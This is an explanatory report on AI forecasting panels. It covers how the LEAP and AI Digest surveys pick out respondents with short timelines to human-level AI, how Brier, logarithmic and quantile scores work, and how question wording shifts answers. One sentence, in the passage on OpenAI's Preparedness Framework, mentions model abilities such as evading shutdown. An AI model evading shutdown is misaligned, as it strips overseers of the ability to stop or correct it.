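# How forecasting panels pick out people with short AI timelines and score their accuracy

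## Timelines, forecasting panels and accuracy scores

A forecasting panel is a group of people who answer the same questions about the future, usually with probabilities or other numbers, so that researchers can compare the answers with each other and later with what happened. Panels on artificial intelligence (AI) forecast how AI systems will score on particular tests, how widely people will use them, and when machines will be able to do most or all human work. A person's beliefs about that date are their *timeline*. Someone with a short timeline expects such machines within a few years, while someone with a long one may expect them after 2060 or doubt that they will ever come.

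Leaders of the large AI companies tend to give early dates, and most experts on the panels give later ones. Anyone making plans around AI has to decide which group to believe, and a record of past forecasts is one of the few kinds of evidence available before those dates arrive.

### Who sits on a panel

Organisers of AI panels recruit domain experts, people with a proven forecasting record, members of the public, or whoever volunteers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey, LEAP, that combines several of these groups. The respondents in its first three rounds were 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, 60 "superforecasters", and about 1,400 members of the American public.

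Organisers recruit superforecasters for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. LEAP's superforecasters either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that these people stayed accurate over several years, which suggests skill and not just luck. However, that skill is in forecasting geopolitics, and organisers did not choose them for their knowledge of AI.

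Other panels are made up of volunteers. The AI Digest, a publication about AI trends, ran a survey of predictions for 2025 and advertised it on X and in its newsletter. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 421 people took part, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030. Such a panel has many members with short timelines to study, but it is a poor guide to what AI researchers or the public think.

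*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes the known weaknesses of each kind of forecaster. Company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they also need to raise money, which may bias their forecasts. AI researchers understand the technology but often have no practice at forecasting. In a 2022 survey, they expected AI to become able to write simple Python code around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had practice at forecasting but knew less about the technology, and they wrongly predicted how fast the computing power used to train AI would grow.

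Forecasters with strong records can have very different AI timelines. The 2022 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of human-level AI by the late 2040s. Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters with a particular interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030 under the same definition. Some of the gap is due to timing, because Samotsvety answered in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. 80,000 Hours attributes some of it to who joins such a team.

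### HLMI, AGI and the shape of a timeline

A date means little without a description of the machine. Two terms dominate, and neither has a single definition.

Most surveys of AI researchers use the term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI). The AI Digest survey described it as "unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which Epoch AI reads as including physical work by robots. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) quotes an older and much less demanding definition from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. That definition requires only that machines do most human professions as well as a typical person. This report uses the stricter definition unless otherwise noted.

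*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an even looser term for AI that matches or beats people across most intellectual work. Panels define it more precisely, but in different ways. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a four-part definition that includes handling objects with a robot. 80,000 Hours argues that the robotics requirement makes this definition too strict, while the lack of any test of long independent projects makes it too lenient.

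Forecasters may also have different events in mind. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from its wide deployment and from measurable effects on jobs or productivity. An AI researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major effect on labour before 2045" could both be right. Small changes in how a survey asks the question also change the answers, as the AI Impacts surveys show.

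Even if everyone agrees on which machine they are forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over years. The single date that people quote is usually its median, the year by which they give a 50% chance that the machine will exist. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore treats each respondent's forecast as a whole curve that rises from year to year, and plots the spread of the curves.

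Forecasters with the same median year can disagree widely about the chance of HLMI arriving soon. For example, two forecasters, Ana and Ben, might both have a median of 2033 in late 2026. Ana thinks reaching HLMI is a matter of steady engineering, and gives it a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and a 95% chance by 2050. Ben thinks current methods will either reach HLMI quickly or stop making progress, so he gives it a 30% chance by the end of 2029 but only 65% by 2050. Any cut-off based on the median year puts them in the same group, while a cut-off of "at least 25% by 2030" could easily include Ben and exclude Ana.

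Conditional questions can also make timelines look shorter than they are. The median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. A single person with these beliefs would have an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Their unconditional median would therefore fall between 2050 and 2065, so quoting "2050" overstates their confidence in an early date.

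### Why score near-term forecasts

A question *resolves* when the organisers settle it by criteria they wrote in advance. "HLMI by 2033" will not resolve for years unless HLMI arrives early. Annual questions (HLMI by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and so on) would resolve sooner, but a record built from them would favour people with long timelines until HLMI arrived. For every year without HLMI, the person who gave the lower probability gets the better score, and the order reverses only in the year it arrives.

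So panels also ask about nearer events, where either camp's forecasts could prove right or wrong. A *capability question* is about what AI systems can do, such as the best score on a mathematics test next December. A *societal question* is about AI's use and effects, such as revenue, jobs and public worry. Where no outside measurement exists, organisers sometimes use a *panel-vote question*, which is resolved by what panel members say later, as with LEAP's AGI question.

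Murphy and colleagues propose using the people who prove most accurate in the short run as a guide to the long run. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, had already suggested a similar approach, noting that many of its milestones were forecast to occur within ten years and would show how reliable individual experts were. Panel members with short timelines need a separate score, because a panel's average forecast can be accurate while theirs are far off, or the reverse.

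Accuracy on near-term questions may not be a good guide to accuracy on long-term ones. 80,000 Hours doubts that skill at predicting current events carries over to radically new ones. Epoch AI raises the narrower problem that a person can expect fast progress on AI tests and still have a long timeline, because they think the tests are a poor measure of progress towards HLMI. If enough people think that way, test scores cannot be used to decide between short and long timelines, however well anyone predicts them.

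Before scoring a short-timeline group, researchers must decide who belongs to it. They can ask a *selection question* about dates and take everyone whose stated year or probability falls on the early side of a cut-off. They can sort people by a related belief, such as how worried they are that AI will cause a catastrophe. They can run a clustering algorithm over many answers to find people who consistently forecast fast progress. Or they can recruit known advocates, such as the members of the AI Futures Project, who publicly revise their forecasts in posts like *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These methods may select different people, and strictly speaking, only a group selected by dates is a short-timeline group.

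### Scores for yes-or-no questions

Let p be the probability that a forecaster gives to Yes, and let y be 1 if the answer turns out to be Yes and 0 if it turns out to be No. The two standard scores are:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the outcome that happened)

Lower Brier and logarithmic scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who says 80% gets a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The corresponding logarithmic scores are −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and −ln 0.2 = 1.61.

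| Forecast for Yes | Brier, if Yes | Brier, if No | Logarithmic, if Yes | Logarithmic, if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Some tournaments add the squared errors for Yes and for No, which doubles the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that part of the literature reverses the sign so that higher is better.

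The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on extreme forecasts. A Brier score on this scale can never be worse than 1, while a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic penalty. The two scores can therefore rank forecasters differently. Suppose two people forecast twenty events, of which nineteen happen, and one says 99.9% every time while the other says 85%. The bolder forecaster has the better average Brier score, 0.050 against 0.058, but the worse average logarithmic score, 0.35 against 0.25, because the single miss adds 6.9 to their total penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel point out more generally that sound scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score has to fit the purpose. The choice can matter a lot for people who make confident claims about the near future.

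### Proper and improper scores

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. Let S(P, Q) be the expected penalty for reporting P while believing Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q, and strictly proper if the two are equal only when P = Q. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper.

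Another way to score a forecaster is to average the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses this reasonable-looking rule as its example of a naive one. A forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the answer is Yes and 0.2 if it is No, and higher is better.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she reports 70%, and 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 if she reports 100%, so she does better by claiming a certainty she doesn't have. The same is true for any belief above 50%, while below 50% the best report is 0%. With the Brier score, where lower is better, she can expect 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 if she reports 100%, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

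Scoring groups by the average probability they gave to what happened therefore biases comparisons between them, even when nobody is trying to game the score. If two groups favor the correct outcome equally often, the one with more extreme probabilities will tend to score higher, whether or not the evidence justified its confidence.

Counting how often each person was on the right side of 50% is a milder case. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes this zero–one score as proper but not strictly proper. Nobody can expect to score better by lying, but 51% and 99% count as the same forecast, so the score ignores how confident each person was beyond which side of 50% they chose.

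Prizes can also undermine a proper score's incentive to forecast honestly. Murphy and colleagues warn that large rewards for the top few places may push people towards extreme forecasts, because a gamble that usually fails is still the best way to finish first.

### Scores for numbers

Many panel questions ask for a quantity, and the forecaster answers with quantiles: a value that they think the truth has a 25% chance of falling below, then the same for 50% and 75%. The quantile loss, or pinball loss, scores each of these separately. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ (0.25, say) and a true value y:

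loss = τ × (y − q) if the truth is at or above the forecast

loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the truth is below it

Say a forecaster gives 40, 55 and 70 as her 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the best score on some test, and the best score turns out to be 80. Her losses are 0.25 × 40 = 10, 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, an average of 10. Had the result been 60, her 75th percentile would have been 10 points too high instead of too low, and its loss would have been only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. The penalty for a 75th percentile that is too high is deliberately smaller, since it is supposed to be above the truth most of the time.

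This scoring rule also encourages a forecaster to report her true beliefs. If she raises her true 75th percentile by one point, there is a 75% chance that her score worsens by 0.25 and a 25% chance that it improves by 0.75. These cancel out, so she gains nothing on average by changing her answer. LEAP uses this rule, which it calls the S-score, for its numerical questions.

A forecast can also be a full probability distribution, as a timeline is. For such forecasts, Waghmare and Ziegel describe the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for the question "will the value be below x?" over every possible x.

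### Combining questions

Raw scores from different questions can't sensibly be added together because they are on different scales. A person's loss might be 3 (billion dollars) on a revenue question and their Brier score 0.25 on a yes-or-no question, so the revenue question would dominate the sum. Researchers therefore standardise each person's score by subtracting the panel's average on that question and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the panel's scores are.

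Suppose the panel's average revenue loss is 6 with a standard deviation of 3, and a forecaster's loss is 3. Her standardized score is (6 − 3)/3 = +1, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. On the yes-or-no question, the panel's average loss is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so her loss of 0.25 becomes −0.5. Her mean score over the two questions is +0.25, or a quarter of a standard deviation better than the panel average. Murphy and colleagues say they often remove extreme values or move them closer to the rest before standardizing, because one absurd answer would inflate the standard deviation and shrink the differences between everyone else's scores.

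Standardising also helps when people skip questions. All questions in the AI Digest survey were optional (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*), and without some adjustment a person could look accurate just by answering the easy ones.

The resulting score is only relative. Zero means average for this panel, so a forecaster can score well above zero on a question that the whole panel got badly wrong. The Relative Brier Score in Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* has the same limitation, because it compares a user's Brier score each day with the median for all current forecasts. If most of a panel has short timelines, people with short timelines are mainly being compared with each other.

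### Interval coverage

Some panels ask for a range as well as a best guess. An 80% credible interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value, and *coverage* is the share of intervals that do contain it. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster should have coverage near 80%, and much lower coverage suggests overconfidence.

Epoch AI calculated coverage, the share of forecasters' intervals that contained the actual outcome, for each numerical question in the AI Digest survey. Coverage ranged from 87.0% for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, to 57.7% (64 of 111 intervals) for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The revenue figure is low, but it is closer to the result of one test than of 111, because everyone was forecasting the same outcome and one surprising year for AI companies could make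 many of them miss together.

Judging an individual is even harder because the survey had only seven such questions. Even if the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated person who answered all seven would give ranges that contain the true answer on four or fewer of them about 15% of the time by chance.

Coverage is also easy to fake. A forecaster could give enormous ranges on four questions and one that is sure to miss on the fifth, and reach exactly 80% coverage without providing any useful information. The quantile loss prevents this. If the ends of an 80% interval are treated as the 10th and 90th percentiles, their losses add up to a tenth of the interval's width, plus the distance from the nearer end to the truth if the truth lies outside. An interval from 20 to 70 has a loss of 5 points when the answer is 40, and 15 when the answer is 80.

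## The AI Digest 2025 survey: forecasters split at 2030

Few forecasting projects have asked people for their timelines and then compared the accuracy of those who gave early and late dates. In the AI Digest's survey of predictions for 2025, respondents gave a year for HLMI and answered up to eleven questions about what would happen by the end of 2025. After the year ended, Epoch AI compared the scores of respondents whose HLMI dates fell on either side of 2030.

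The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith and colleagues recruited its 421 respondents through X, their newsletter and their own networks. Some well-known AI researchers, including Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Peter Wildeford, shared their forecasts, which may have brought in some of their followers. About 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Epoch AI describes this mix of views as fairly common in the AI safety community.

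The selection question asked respondents for the year by which they saw a 50% probability of HLMI that could do every *cognitive* task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is easier to meet than Epoch AI's version, which omits the word "cognitive". Half the panel answered 2030 or earlier, and 90% answered 2040 or earlier.

Epoch AI put everyone who answered 2030 or earlier in one group and everyone who gave a later year in the other. It grouped them only by timeline, not by their views on risk, profession or past accuracy. Since the panel's median answer was 2030, the cut-off splits the panel roughly in half, although Epoch AI does not give the size of each group.

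### Forecasts and outcomes

Five of the eleven questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. The organisers chose them to track how well AI could do the work of AI research:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A system scores 0 for the starting code and 1 for matching an expert's reference solution.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software faults to fix.
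- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions.
- OSWorld has several hundred everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.
- FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems.

The survey had two more numerical questions, one on company revenue and one on public concern. The table gives the panel's median forecast and the outcome for each of the seven questions. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

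| Question | Starting value given | Median forecast | Outcome | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
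| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents wrote and suggests two causes for the Cybench error. Some people called the test hard without extrapolating the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these might attract scrutiny. The organisers had also given an outdated starting value of 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model.

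Some of the outcomes are less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the question was resolved using a somewhat different test from the one respondents had forecast.

The forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24% on the test, where the previous best was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high after it. These errors largely cancelled out, so the pooled figure of 40% was close to the outcome.

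Four questions were about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a document under which the company rated its models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance that the rating for model autonomy, which covers abilities such as evading shutdown, would do the same. Both ratings rose. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but it did. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much the models could help non-experts with biology. The fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

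The Brier scores for those three median forecasts are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% every time. This result depends on the decision to score the chemical and biological question. OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, and a month later Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark that question as ambiguous. If they had, the other two scores would have averaged 0.14.

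The biggest miss was on revenue, where the three companies' combined annualised total (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) reached nearly twice the median forecast. An outdated starting value explains part of the gap. The organisers gave respondents a starting total of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting value. If respondents forecast by multiplying the value they saw, the same multiple of $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest came from revenue growing about 4.8-fold in a year, which few respondents expected.

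Cotra, who came third on the survey's leaderboard, made the same mistake. She reports in a review of her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she forecast $17 billion. She had misread the question as asking for total revenue over the year, but decided this made little difference because she had simply multiplied the organisers' starting value by a growth rate.

By contrast, the panel overestimated how much public concern would grow. Respondents expected the share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's monthly poll to more than quadruple, but it rose by roughly half. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number such as 1% or 2%. The few who forecast more than 5% tended to expect job losses and safety worries to make AI a higher priority.

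The 80% intervals followed a similar pattern. On average, they contained the actual result 81% of the time for the five benchmarks, almost exactly as intended, and 65% of the time for revenue and public concern. But only 35% to 40% of the people who answered each question gave a usable interval, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI has not published coverage for each timeline group, so it is unknown whether people with short timelines gave ranges that were too narrow.

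### How the organisers scored people

The survey's entry page, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, said that people who scored well might appear on a leaderboard but did not state a scoring rule. Eli Lifland, one of the three organisers, later chose the scoring method and took charge of resolving the questions. He explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because of this role. Neither that post nor Epoch AI's analysis describes the scoring method.

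The published leaderboard scores run from around −6 to 2, where higher is better, and both timeline groups average close to zero. Brier scores and quantile losses always have the same sign, so Lifland probably measured each person against a reference point such as the panel average. The standardised scores described earlier work like this, with +1 meaning one standard deviation better than average. They would also explain why the range extends further below zero than above it, since a very wrong forecast can fall much further below the average than an exactly right one can rise above it.

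It is less clear whether the scores used the optional 80% intervals or only each person's best guess. A score based on best guesses measures only how close they were to the outcome, so two groups could tie even if one was badly overconfident. This would be a serious gap in the test, since people with short timelines are often accused of overconfidence.

### The gap between the groups

On the five benchmarks, the later group did slightly better than the 2030-or-earlier group, with a mean score of +0.059 versus −0.014 and a median of +0.088 versus +0.023. Epoch AI ran a t-test and got p = 0.39, which means that a gap in means at least this large would appear by chance about 39% of the time if the groups were equally accurate on average.

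A p-value that high does not show that the groups were equally good. A confidence interval is more informative, because it gives the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well. Epoch AI does not publish one, but the p-value and the two means are enough to reconstruct it approximately:

Gap = 0.059 − (−0.014) = 0.073

A two-sided p-value of 0.39 corresponds to a gap of about 0.86 standard errors

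Standard error ≈ 0.073 / 0.86 ≈ 0.085

95% confidence interval ≈ 0.073 ± 1.96 × 0.085, or about −0.09 to +0.24

This interval runs from a 0.09 advantage for the early group to a 0.24 advantage for the later group. If the 380 people who answered the RE-Bench question were split evenly into two groups of 190, a standard error of 0.085 would imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.085 × √(190/2) ≈ 0.83. The interval would then run from about 0.1 standard deviations in favour of the early group to about 0.3 in favour of the later one.

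If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the later-timeline group would have a better score than a randomly chosen person from the earlier group between 47% and 58% of the time. Which side of 2030 someone chose was therefore almost useless for guessing how well they did on these benchmarks. The data rule out a large advantage for either group but are consistent with a modest one, more likely for the later group.

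Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI sooner tended to predict higher benchmark scores, and it plots the difference for FrontierMath. The two groups still scored about the same, partly because the outcomes fell on both sides of the panel's median. Cybench and OSWorld came in above the median, which favored higher forecasts, while SWE-bench Verified came in below it, which favored lower ones. The other two results were close to the median, so forecasts equally far above and below it did about equally well.

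Response dates also complicate the comparison, because people who answered after the o3 announcement knew more than those who answered in early December. This seems to have helped them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st out of 413 overall but 8th among the 138 people who answered before the announcement. Later respondents therefore held 33 of the 40 places above him (83%), though they made up only 67% of the leaderboard.

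The announcement may also have led some respondents to give an earlier date for HLMI. If so, the early group contained more people who had seen o3's results, which gave it an advantage unrelated to skill. Epoch AI's comparison does not adjust for this. It would be fairer to compare early and late timelines separately among those who answered before the announcement and those who answered after it.

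### Hundreds of respondents, five outcomes

The t-test treats the respondents as a sample from a larger population of possible respondents. It only helps judge whether the gap would have looked similar if the organisers had asked different people of the same kind about the same five benchmarks. Anyone deciding whose forecasts to trust next year needs to know whether the gap would hold on different questions, and for that purpose the sample size is at most five.

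Suppose that people with short timelines typically forecast 70% on some new test, and people with longer timelines forecast 60%. If the best system scores 72%, nearly everyone in the short-timeline group beats nearly everyone in the longer-timeline group, and with 10,000 respondents the p-value would be tiny. If the best system scores 58% instead, the longer-timeline group wins with an equally tiny p-value. Adding respondents would show more precisely what each group believes, but not whether the next score will be closer to 72% or 58%.

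The confidence interval above leaves out a source of error. The gap between the groups varies from one benchmark to another, so five benchmarks give only a rough estimate of its long-run average. Epoch AI has not published the gap for each benchmark, but if the variation had a standard deviation of, for illustration, 0.2, the resulting error in a five-question average would be 0.2/√5 ≈ 0.09, about as large as the error from sampling people. Combining the two would widen the interval to roughly −0.17 to +0.31.

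Even a win on all five benchmarks would have been weak evidence that one group was more skilled. If the groups were equally skilled and each benchmark were an independent coin flip, one group or the other would win all five about 6% of the time (1 in 16), which misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The benchmarks are also not fully independent, since a single strong model can raise scores on several at once.

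Cotra's forecasts show how quickly the direction of a forecaster's errors can change. By her own account, she somewhat overestimated progress in 2025 on nearly all benchmarks except FrontierMath. In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year the best AI system would be able to complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March this already looked clearly too low. Lowering her January forecast to correct for her optimism in 2025 would have made it less accurate.

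### Short timelines in the later group

The 2030 cut-off also makes the contrast between the two groups weaker than it sounds. Lifland, one of the best-known people with short timelines, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and progress speeds up dramatically. Yet Epoch AI points out that his median for AGI was around 2031 when he wrote about his disagreement with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. This survey would put a forecaster with either man's median in the *later* group.

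Most of the later group gave dates much closer to Lifland's. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and another 40%, or about four-fifths of the later group, expected it between 2031 and 2040. Experts on the LEAP panel gave a median of 2050 for AGI, even assuming it arrives this century. They defined AGI differently, but most of them would still have considered an answer of 2035 early. Epoch AI's split therefore mainly compares people who expect HLMI very soon with people who expect it fairly soon.

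Splitting the panel at 2040 would give a sharper contrast, but only about 40 respondents expected HLMI after that year. With the same spread in individual scores, the 95% interval would extend about 0.28 on either side of the estimated gap, compared with 0.17 for the split at 2030. A test based on each person's stated year instead of two groups would use more of the information in the data, since it would treat 2031 as close to 2030 and far from 2060. But it could not make up for the shortage of people who expect HLMI after 2040, whom the organisers' recruitment mostly failed to reach.

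Benchmark forecasts may also not reveal why Lifland's and Erdil's timelines differ. Epoch AI attributes much of their disagreement to different views on how closely benchmarks track progress towards HLMI. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar gap between benchmark forecasts and timelines among the LEAP experts. Their median year for an AI system that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours was 2030, twenty years before their median for AGI.

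Accuracy on the benchmark questions also doesn't favor short timelines, because the people who expected HLMI after 2030 did at least as well on them as the early group. The AI Futures Project noted that the panel had a median of 2030 for HLMI and was about right on benchmarks, which "would naively indicate" that HLMI is on track for 2030. The same reasoning would support the later group's dates just as much.

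### Capabilities and usefulness

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him. A panel with short timelines predicted benchmark scores well but had a mixed record on real-world effects.

Such a split is reasonable to expect because benchmark tasks tend to be tidy, with clear goals and quick feedback, while real jobs involve huge bodies of existing work and many tasks that run in parallel. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, which measures skills that matter for AI research, but a high score does not imply that AI systems could automate that research. A forecaster could therefore predict every benchmark in the table correctly and still greatly overestimate how much AI will change the workplace.

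However, the survey offers only weak evidence for the second half of Patel's claim, that AI is becoming useful only at the pace that people with long timelines predict. Only the revenue question measured how much people were willing to pay for AI, and revenue grew much faster than a panel with short timelines expected. Epoch AI itself raises this as a possible counterexample. Cotra noticed that her own forecasts were too high on benchmarks and far too low on revenue, the reverse of the usual pattern. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since companies may buy AI tools before they know whether the tools help. Even so, the revenue result is hard to reconcile with this half of Patel's claim.

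The panel's overestimate of public concern is weak evidence for the claim. Gallup's question measures what Americans worry about most, and people could use AI every day without ranking it above the economy or immigration. The risk ratings do not fit the pattern either, because the panel's main error there was to underestimate what OpenAI would report.

Testing Patel's claim properly would require separate scores for the two timeline groups on revenue and public concern, but Epoch AI's published comparison covers only the benchmarks. Binksmith and colleagues plotted the forecasts on every question by respondents' views on risk and by their experience in AI, but those plots don't show how accurate the forecasts were. They also found that people who gave high forecasts on one question tended to give high forecasts on most others. If the early group followed that pattern, it probably came closer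 on revenue and missed by more on public concern.

The few individual results available do not settle the matter. The AI Futures Project reported the ranks of three staff members who agreed to be named: Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. All three were in the top tenth of the leaderboard. Compared with other respondents, they did especially well on Cybench, where progress exceeded the panel's forecast, and on public concern, which rose less than the panel expected. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, and in each case they had predicted too much progress. So people associated with fast AI progress can expect smaller social effects from it than the panel does. But the three are colleagues who probably discuss these questions with one another, so their results are close to a single data point, and the post does not give the HLMI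 dates they entered in the survey.

The organisers ran a second survey in January 2026, with questions on topics including benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. The questions cover all of 2026, so the survey can't be fully scored until the year is over. A second set of outcomes would make the comparison between forecasters with early and late timelines more informative, particularly if the organisers publish each group's score on every question.

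## The AI Impacts surveys: how wording changes a person's timeline

Epoch AI sorted the AI Digest respondents into two groups using a single answer from each person. Experiments by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, suggest that such an answer depends heavily on the question's wording. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016, using nearly the same questions each time.

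The organisers write to every recent author they can reach from leading machine-learning venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and the organisers added four more venues from 2023. This selects people by profession, not by timelines, views on risk or past accuracy. The last two columns give the year when the panel's combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
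|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the dates for the first three surveys. AI Impacts published the fourth only in September 2026, and its figures here come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The organisers of that survey received 2,052 replies from 19,874 invitations, but removed people they had invited by mistake.

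With response rates this low, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) describes several precautions, including payments, reminders and an invitation that mentioned only "the future of AI progress". The organisers also compared response rates across groups. In 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond. They also expected HLMI sooner, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the panel's date slightly earlier. Portfolio adds that the 2024 survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

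In the 2023 survey, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Many of the rest were probably working out a date as they filled in the form, which would make them more sensitive to how the questions were worded.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two wordings of its timeline question. Under the *fixed-probabilities* wording, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Under the *fixed-years* wording, they estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve of probability over time, so the two halves of the panel should produce roughly the same forecast.

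In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years under the fixed-probabilities wording and after 34 years under the fixed-years wording. The fixed-years wording also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. The 17-year gap in 2023 is larger than the 13 years by which the overall HLMI date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

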